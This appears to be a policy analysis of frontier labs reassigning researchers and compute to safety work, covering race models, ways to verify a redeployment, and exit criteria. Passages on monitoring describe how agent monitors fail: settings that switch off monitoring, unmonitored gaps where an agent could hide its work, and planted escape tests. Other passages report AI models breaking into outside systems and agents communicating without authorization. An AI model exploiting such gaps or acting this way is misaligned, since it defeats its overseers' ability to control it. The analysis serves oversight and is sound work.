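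No lab has reported changing its performance reviews for reassigned staff. The safety lead could write their reviews for the months they spend on safety work, and judge auditors on how thoroughly they search, including whether they find flaws that colleagues planted. Judging auditors by the number of alerts they close would encourage them to dismiss real faults as false alarms.

A lab could also let researchers take their compute with them. In Gan's illustrative lab, where capabilities research has ten times as many chips as safety research, moving a tenth of the capabilities researchers with their share of the chips would double safety's compute. The nearest thing to a test is OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute, although it applied to a team rather than to individuals. It failed partly because nobody had defined the amount. When OpenAI shifted compute towards alignment and monitoring in 2026,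 it again gave no amount that its researchers could check. A more reliable promise would specify a number of chip-hours per week, starting on the day of the move, that executives could not reduce until the posting ended.

If a lab asks for volunteers before ordering anyone to move, the people who move should work harder and stay longer. Google's reliability rotation worked this way. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that it asked for volunteers for its 2026 security work. In an emergency, a lab could give people two days to volunteer and then assign staff to the remaining jobs.

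If a lab relies on volunteers, the first to come forward will often be the researchers most worried about the models they are building. Their old teams would then have fewer people likely to notice a warning sign or argue for stopping a training run. The lab should therefore ask some volunteers to stay on their teams and order a few of their less worried colleagues to move to safety work instead.

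## When one company moves and its rivals do not

Even if every researcher agreed to move, the company would lose time on its next model, and its rivals could use that time. The argument against moving alone is that a less careful rival would then take the lead and build the most capable models, leaving the world in more danger than if the first company had kept going. How strong this argument is depends on how much of its lead the company loses, who ends up in front, and how much safer the move makes the company's own models.

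### How much lead a move costs

Suppose that progress on capabilities depends equally on staff and compute:

speed = √(staff × compute)

This estimate assumes that a lab's speed of capabilities progress is the square root of its staff times its compute, with all three measured as shares of their usual levels. The equal weighting of staff and compute is an assumption. A lab that moves 30 percent of its capabilities staff to safety works at √0.7, or about 84 percent, of its usual speed, and loses about half a month of progress over three months. If it also moves 30 percent of its research compute, its speed falls to 70 percent and it loses 0.9 months. If it stops capabilities work entirely, it loses all three months.

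The estimated delay from moving staff alone depends on how much staff and compute each contribute to progress. Moving the same people would set the company back about 0.3 months if staff counted for 30 percent of progress and compute for 70, and about 0.7 months if those weights were reversed.

The formula treats all staff as average. A lab could lose far more than half a month if it moved the few people who can fix a failing training run, or almost nothing if it moved people from its least promising projects. Returning staff also need time to pick up their old work. But some safety work, such as repairing RL environments, speeds up capabilities work.

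A stop sets a lab back by less time than it lasts if the lab's compute keeps growing. In Gan's 18-month model, a lab's compute keeps doubling while its research stands still, so the lab resumes with more chips. By his formulas, a three-month stop would delay the end of the period by about 1.1 months if it came at the start, and by about 2.6 months if it came three months before the end. The lab has to keep buying chips throughout, which is harder if the stop also cuts its revenue.

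How long a lead lasts also depends on what followers can copy. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. China's progress would slow too, because much of it comes from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If only one American company stopped, China would slow less, because it could copy that company's American rivals instead.

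The same group points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government. If a lab races ahead with weak security, a rival may steal the models it builds. Slowing capabilities work while strengthening security could therefore leave the lab with a larger lead in the end. Moving engineers to security, as Anthropic did in the spring, might not reduce a company's lead at all over a rival that steals its models.

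The commercial cost of a short delay also seems bearable. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. It still raised a record sum in its November share sale. But OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 at about the same time, so Anthropic's closest rival was also held back.

A company that moves alone recovers some of what it gives up. Albergotti argued in his opinion column *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (2026) that for an AI company "safety is the product", because a company whose models are unreliable won't last. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August pause. Neither offered figures, but losing people permanently would slow a lab for longer than lending them to safety work.

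### Whether a rival moves in front

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. All teams have the same level of enmity, e, which measures how much they mind losing. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

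Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which is also roughly the most it can expect to gain from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to challenge as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), so the leader can be as safe as

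s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. Against a rival that minds losing only half as much, it can afford a safety level of 0.6.

In this model, a lab gives up some of its lead when it puts more effort into safety. A lab with a large lead can move many people to safety work and still finish first, but a lab level with its rivals falls behind if it moves anyone. The argument against moving alone is therefore much weaker for labs with larger leads.

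Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also give the overall chance of disaster. The results below use μ = 2, which means differences in capability matter about twice as much as differences in safety.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
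| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. Danger also rises when teams know more about capabilities. This is a problem for a lab that wants to explain a pause, since announcing that its new model is too dangerous to keep training shows rivals roughly how far ahead it is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, however, that secrecy can damage the trust that agreements need.

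The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. That fits 2026 badly, since AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organizations' systems. It also assumes that teams choose their safety level once, but a lab can watch what its rivals do and respond.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a two-player race. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

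The experiment did not support the hypotheses registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 percent, and players' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also chose it more often, although this result was less robust.

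If lab executives behave like these players, a rival that sees a lab move people to safety may become slightly more careful, partly because it is now ahead. The lab that moved people would be the one under pressure to cut corners. This is weak evidence about companies, because the players risked only their own setbacks and nobody had billions of dollars at stake.

It is also hard to say which rival is less careful. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training and Anthropic carried on, although Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public. Both could have believed they were acting responsibly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. If every lab thinks it is the most careful, each can use the argument against moving alone, and none will move.

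### Whether total risk rises

Most attempts to quantify the danger draw on one worked example by the AI Futures Project. In it, full-speed development takes 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the chance that AI irreversibly takes over is 75 percent. Under a "safety-case regime", outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would cap that risk. This would reduce the chance of takeover to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

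The group says it is "highly uncertain" about how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is, and that its numbers are only an example. The numbers are judgments, with no record of past takeoffs to check them against. The example also assumes a rule that binds every American company, so it can't show what one company would achieve by slowing down alone. The year or so available for slowing down comes from the country's lead over China, and a single company's lead over other American labs may be much smaller.

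The group translates the 40 percent into an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies, which adds up to about 42 percent over 18 months. If the regime stretched that period to 30 months, the same monthly risk would add up to about 60 percent, so a slower takeoff would need a lower cap.

Gan uses the example to estimate what one lab's restraint would achieve. Three equal labs each start with half their compute in capabilities research, and a disaster at any of them harms everyone. If one lab cuts that share to almost nothing for the whole period, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A rule holding all three to the same low share would reduce it to 6 percent. If one lab cuts to 10 percent, the chance falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent under a rule holding all three to 10 percent.

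In this model, one lab's restraint lowers total risk, contrary to the argument, but much less than a rule for every lab would. A redeployment lasting a few months would be a much smaller restraint. Gan finds that rivals' response to a small cut from the starting point depends on how large the prize for winning is compared with everything else a lab would lose in a catastrophe. With his numbers the two effects cancel, and the rivals don't change speed.

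The model also treats all three labs as equally careful, so it leaves out what worries people most, that a less careful rival might win. A rough calculation can include this. In Gan's contest, each month of head start raises a lab's odds of winning by about 8 percent. Suppose three labs are level, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent if the careful lab wins and 40 percent if either rival does. The 20 and 40 percent figures are invented.

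| Three-month move | Lead lost | Careful lab's chance of winning | Cut in its own risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.3% | |
| 30 percent of staff | 0.5 months | 32.5% | 0.5 points |
| 30 percent of staff and compute | 0.9 months | 31.9% | 0.9 points |
| Full stop | 3 months | 28.5% | 3.4 points |

A staff move is worthwhile if it reduces the careful lab's own risk from 20 to 19.5 percent, a small reduction to expect from several hundred people. A full stop has to reduce it to 16.6 percent. At the rate of safety learning that Gan fits to the AI Futures example, three extra months of safety research at the usual level would reduce the risk by about 4 percentage points, so even a full stop would be worthwhile, though only by a small margin.

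The calculation depends most on how much finishing first matters. If the first lab to finish always won and all three labs were level, any delay would make the careful lab lose, and total risk would rise from 33 to 40 percent however much safer its own model became. Someone who expects the winner to take everything therefore has good reason to oppose moving alone, and much more reason than someone who expects customers to switch between similar models, as they do now.

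### What the companies and their critics say

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it wouldn't pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Armstrong and colleagues' model links lead and safety in the same way. The company therefore promises least when the race is closest, which is when its staff would be most tempted to cut corners.

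Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own but left the pace of development to collective action. In Gan's summary, Amodei argues that slower capability gains could allow an extra year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing. Amodei also thinks that current models let safety researchers achieve much more than they could a few years earlier. If he is right, the case for moving people now is stronger.

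Sam Altman has attached fewer conditions. According to Axios, he wrote in August that OpenAI had always said "we would take action" if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. That action doesn't depend on what rivals do, and OpenAI did act alone that month. But the statement leaves OpenAI to judge when capabilities have got too far ahead and what action to take.

Employees of the leading labs took a position between these in their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei and the Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark were among the first 1,134 signers, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. As thezvi notes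 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked for the means to slow down later and didn't call for a change of pace now. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

That headline refers to a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives the version that supporters of racing have in mind. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

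Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs leave out most of the danger. Racing makes several separate catastrophes more likely, including a war to stop a rival from building the AI first, and these would harm the winner too. They also doubt that the first country to build such an AI could dominate the others. If the danger reduces the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and of a race between both sides from 2 to 1, then holding back is the better choice for anyone who thinks the other side is more likely than not to hold back too. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because one side's choice affects the other's. They write mainly about countries, but a lab deciding whether to move its staff faces the same question about its rivals.

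People who reject slowing down mostly point to China and the economy. Axios reported that American labs and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give up the lead to Chinese developers, whose openly available models are closing the gap. It also reported that roughly 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the AI race.

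Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe another argument for speed, which is that alignment research depends on more capable models, both to study and to help with the work. This is a stronger argument against a long halt than against moving staff, because a lab that lends 30 percent of its capabilities researchers to safety for three months still has its newest model and has more people studying it.

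### What rivals did after the 2026 pauses

OpenAI's August pause is the closest thing to a test of whether rivals follow. Four days before OpenAI disclosed it, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios. Anthropic did not follow with a comparable pause. It did halt risky RL environments that summer, but in response to break-ins by its own models.

On September 29, during OpenAI's second pause, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies build models, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

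OpenAI's pauses don't seem to have set it back much, since it still released Astra in early September, but it has published no estimate of the delay to later models. The pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, were also too short to show whether a rival would overtake a lab that stopped for three months.

### What would make moving first cheaper

A lab that moves researchers to safety work could publish what they find. If its monitoring methods or fixes to training practices work at other companies, a rival that gets ahead will at least be safer. Publishing safety findings also gives away less of the lab's lead than publishing capability findings, although the two are sometimes hard to separate.

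The AI Futures Project suggests that the government require companies to spend a minimum share of compute, perhaps 5 percent at first and 25 percent later, on safety research whose code and results they publish. Publication would discourage companies from using this compute for capabilities research, because they would pay for the chips and share the benefits with every competitor. The group admits that companies might keep their best production code out of such research, which would make the results less useful.

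Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would slow to the pace that suits the whole industry. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and their findings would reach foreign rivals too.

Joint commitments would remove more of the disadvantage. If three labs each moved 30 percent of their capabilities staff for three months, each would lose about half a month of progress and their order would stay the same. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a similar arrangement, in which all developers pause when one of them finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. But a lab that secretly kept its staff on capabilities work would gain on all the others, so a pledge without checks is unlikely to hold.

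Checks could also let labs slow down gradually. The AI Futures Project suggests that if every company trusted the same risk assessments, each could slow down as the others did, although any one could still restart the race. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" as part of a verified slowdown between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

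Companies that agree on the pace of research may also worry about competition law, since an agreement among rivals to produce less is usually illegal. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, American authorities judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan argues for treating safety standards and limits on research pace differently from agreements on prices or output. He cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the regular meetings planned under the September accord may raise antitrust concerns. Advance clearance from the Department of Justice would let lab executives discuss staff moves without that risk, but wouldn't oblige them to make any.

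In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously, and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The company said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

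If OpenAI kept its promise to help a qualifying project that is ahead of it, a leading lab could move staff to safety work and receive OpenAI's help instead of being overtaken by it. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and it has strong commercial reasons to decide that a rival doesn't. The promise also applies only when OpenAI is behind, so a lab that lost its lead by moving people to safety work could lose its claim to help just when it needed it.

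## Checking the move is real and deciding when it ends

When one lab goes first, its board, regulators, and any rival deciding whether to slow down need to know whether it has really moved anyone. Even an honest announcement can mislead. Shortly after Anthropic described its spring effort, ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company "is seconding" 150 product engineers to security, although Anthropic had written that most of those teams met their exit criteria by early summer.

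### A checklist and the records behind it

| What to check | Record that would prove it | How a lab could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff moved | Dated list of names with old and new managers, compared with calendars, on-call rotas and code changes | Count new hires, existing security staff and people who only join a daily call |
| Compute moved with them | The cluster's log of chip-hours per project, from three months before the order onwards | Rename a capabilities run, hand over the oldest chips, or report a share of a smaller total |
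| Work named as stopped | List of projects with old and new deadlines, plus logs showing that no new runs started | List projects that were ending anyway, or leave AI agents working on them |
| Criteria for return | A document that predates the move, with every later change and the name of whoever approved it | Write the criteria after seeing the results, or let the team judge itself |
| Results published | Failed tests as well as successful ones, with an outsider's statement about what the company cut | Publish counts of work done and leave out whether it helped |

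The useful measure of how many staff have moved is the total change in the share of each person's week spent on safety. Suppose a lab announces that 200 people have moved. If 60 were already security staff, 40 are new hires, and 50 of the other 100 still spend half their time on their old projects, the lab has moved the equivalent of 75 people.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closest to such a record. It reports that the workweeks OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, through both hiring and reassignment. But OpenAI measured this itself, and a rise in hours doesn't necessarily mean a change in priorities. If all research workweeks had grown by 50 percent over the same months, safety's share would have risen by only 18 percent.

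Compute figures are also easy to misread. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* said OpenAI's monitoring took a fifth of a computing cluster, but the company had estimated that it took compute equal to 20 percent of that used for the inference being monitored. An evaluator should ask for the number of chip-hours and the total they come from.

AI agents make the third item harder to check. An engineer can move to the security team but leave 20 agents running her old experiments and supervise them in the evening. The project could then lose all its people and still make progress, so the list of stopped work should include agents' jobs.

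### Safety work in name only

The simplest way to fake a redeployment is to relabel capabilities projects as safety. The relabeling isn't necessarily dishonest, because repairing training tasks and improving reward models serve both purposes. An evaluator could ask for a project's plan from before the order. If the plan, staff and measure of success haven't changed, the lab has only relabeled the project.

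Results can mislead in the same way. *Safetywashing* (2024), named for the practice of presenting general AI progress as safety progress, compared dozens of chat models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and training compute. Many of the safety scores rose with capability. A lab could therefore report better safety scores by releasing a larger model, without moving any researchers to safety work. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison on the models of 2026, which are very different from the chat models of 2024.

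A lab can correct for this by crediting the safety team only with the improvement that capability doesn't explain:

credit = measured score − score expected at that level of capability

Suppose that on a lab's earlier models, honesty test scores rose two points for each extra point on a capability index. A new model is 5 points more capable and scores 13 points higher on honesty. Capability would account for 10 of those points, so at most 3 can be credited to the safety work. But the study warns that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A test can be unrelated to capability because it measures nothing useful.

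Reassigned researchers who keep their old duties are harder to spot from records, since a manager's requests for "a quick look" may never appear in a project log. The easiest check is to ask all reassigned researchers each week, anonymously, how many hours they spent on their old project.

Staff also tend to work on whatever went wrong last, so they can fix every fault behind the last incident while the next one develops elsewhere. The evaluator could compare the finished repairs with a list of possible dangers drawn up by people who didn't work on the incident. If nearly all the repairs address only one or two dangers, the lab should widen the work before anyone returns to capabilities research.

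The last common failure is returning early, which is most likely just before a launch, when the old team needs its engineers and the remaining safety work looks like tidying up. Usually someone has lowered a threshold or reclassified unfinished items as future work, rather than lied about the criteria, so the document needs a record of changes. Anthropic made such a change publicly when it postponed two security projects and recorded the new date in its roadmap.

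### Writing an exit criterion

An exit criterion should specify what staff will measure, as a share of what total, who will measure it, what result is good enough and how long that result must last. OpenAI similarly advises outside testers to state in their reports the exact claim that a test was designed to check.

"Monitoring covers 99 percent of our agents" would be a bad criterion for monitoring, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, would have met it in July 2026. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR found 99.2 percent of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. But METR estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent was eligible among agents that used OpenAI's strongest models through the Responses API, the interface through which software calls those models. "Eligible" means only that the monitor could have examined the activity. CNA's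 *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that the evaluators also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents.

A better criterion would be:

*For 28 days in a row, the monitor examines at least 99 percent of the text and actions produced by all internal agents, counted from the servers that run the models. The security team lists what is in the other 1 percent and why. No agent can change the monitor's settings. An outside tester plants 300 escape attempts at times the staff don't know, across every kind of run, and a person starts reviewing each one within 30 minutes.*

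The test uses 300 attempts because a monitor with a true miss rate of 1 percent would catch all of them only about 5 percent of the time, so a perfect result is good evidence that the rate is lower. To allow one miss, the lab would need about 475 attempts for the same confidence. The result applies only to attempts like the planted ones. The list of what goes unmonitored matters because an agent that wants to hide could do all its work in those places.

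For alignment, "the model deceives its testers in fewer than 1 percent of cases" would be a bad criterion, because the team could meet it by training the model on the test. A more capable model might also score better without being more honest.

The best a lab can do is probably to set a standard for how thoroughly people have looked:

*Two groups that didn't train the model search it for hidden aims for four weeks, using tests that nobody has used in training. Beforehand, each group has to find the hidden behaviour in at least 8 of 10 models that others have deliberately trained to have one. The groups report every sign of deception, and an outside evaluator agrees with the explanation of each. The result expires when training resumes.*

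The lab can use this criterion to decide when a search is complete, but meeting it doesn't show that the model is aligned. Engineers would still need a fixed date for returning to capabilities work, because one suspicious result could prolong the search for months.

Alignment evidence is harder to specify because it concerns what a model would do in situations nobody has tried. Engineers can count how much agent activity reaches a monitor, and a planted escape attempt is fairly similar to a real one, but a planted deception may not be similar to a real one. Suppose managers believe there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and auditors who find 80 percent of planted aims find nothing. If real hidden aims are equally easy to find, the chance falls to about 5 percent. If they are half as easy to find, it falls only to 13 percent, and nobody knows which assumption is closer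 to the truth.

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), has an agreement with OpenAI to assess four claims. As thezvi quotes them, the claims are that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A lab could base a separate criterion for ending the move on each claim, starting with the fourth. If that claim is false, a clean record in internal use means little, because a model could have attempted subversion without anyone noticing.

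### What outsiders can see now

Testing a finished model can't show whether a company has moved its staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. Apollo wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with the same access as employees.

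Anthropic has come closest to letting outsiders check that researchers have really moved. In October 2026 it announced that METR's staff would get office space, hardware and access to internal tools and systems, according to a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. With that access METR could probably check a staff list against what people are working on, although nothing suggests that Anthropic has asked it to.

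OpenAI's four embedded assessors can see less. Besides Apollo, METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest RL run, Transluce will examine its alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can talk substantively. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

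These limits would badly hamper anyone checking a move of staff, though they might not matter much to someone studying a training run. The evaluator most needs to hear from the engineer who officially works on safety but still spends her days on the next model. She is unlikely to speak frankly if the company has to know first, especially after the October firings. thezvi also notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

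Evaluators also need to choose the period they examine. According to METR (2026), OpenAI limited the investigation of the Hugging Face attack to June 26 through July 13. But Casar (2026), a member of Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that an OpenAI team had noticed agents communicating without authorization in late May and nobody escalated it. Investigators could learn a lot about the attack from the period they were given, but little about why the company missed the early sign. Evaluators who can see only the weeks after a redeployment order have the same problem, because they can't compare those weeks with an earlier period.

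Outside evaluators' freedom to publish varies more than it should. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI had the final say in 2025 over what material from outside testers went into its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. After the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt were able to state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cuts they noted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a similar statement.

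The monitoring pilot that ran from July 21 to August 11 gave evaluators unusually deep access but was a step back on publication. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the evaluators could read OpenAI's code and monitor settings and interviewed about a dozen staff. They wrote a 61-page report for the company. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

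The November terms are better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Published documents are less useful for checking that researchers have moved. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, on misalignment and on automated research, and neither is about staffing. OpenAI writes safety cases, documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and will share some of that material with Transluce. A regulator could require a lab to write a safety case before each large training run and state in it which exit criteria staff have met,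 which would tie the check to a date managers care about.

Public officials have mostly had to ask companies for information. Casar complained that Anthropic had not released its logs and had not fully explained which period, models and types of test its review of 141,006 runs covered. He also asked whether the company could affirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones, and there was in fact a fourth. A court can order a company to hand over documents, which an official can't do by letter. California has sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such a case could bring out staffing records that no evaluator has seen.

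A company that gives outsiders access voluntarily can end it at any time. ITPro reported that Anthropic left the UK's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so. A board is better placed than any outsider to check a redeployment, because it can demand the staff list and hire someone to verify it.

### Return everyone, keep some, or raise the share

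When the criteria are met, the lab has to decide how many people go back. That depends a lot on whether the emergency left recurring work. Closing a hole in a sandbox mostly leaves little, but a new monitor produces alerts every day that somebody has to read.

Suppose a lab moved 150 people to safety work, and three months later the repairs are done. Reading alerts now takes 25 people, recertifying training tasks takes 10 and attacking the lab's own defences takes 5. The lab should keep 40 people on safety work and let 110 return. If it sent everyone back, the existing safety staff would have to absorb the work of 40 people, and alerts would go unread.

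A fixed headcount isn't enough at a company that is growing fast. If a lab has 1,000 technical staff and doubles within a year, the same 40 people fall from 4 percent to 2 percent of the total, while the number of agents they watch probably more than doubles. Anthropic's security team had this problem before the spring effort. A fast-growing lab should set a minimum share of staff and compute, and check it every year with the same records it used for the move. Microsoft's lapse after 2002 suggests that someone also has to be responsible for maintaining that minimum.

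Keeping a larger share of researchers on safety permanently may add little once the obvious work is done, particularly in research that is short of good ideas. But Gan's best schedule for compute starts high and steps down slowly as models improve, which favours releasing people in stages over several months. The lab could then find out what it still needs before everyone has left.

The research chief shouldn't make this decision alone, for the same reason he or she might be slow to give the order. The board could ask the safety lead how many people the recurring work needs and have an outside evaluator check the estimate. If capabilities managers negotiate for their engineers one at a time, most of the 40 will probably be back on the next model before anyone has decided they should return.
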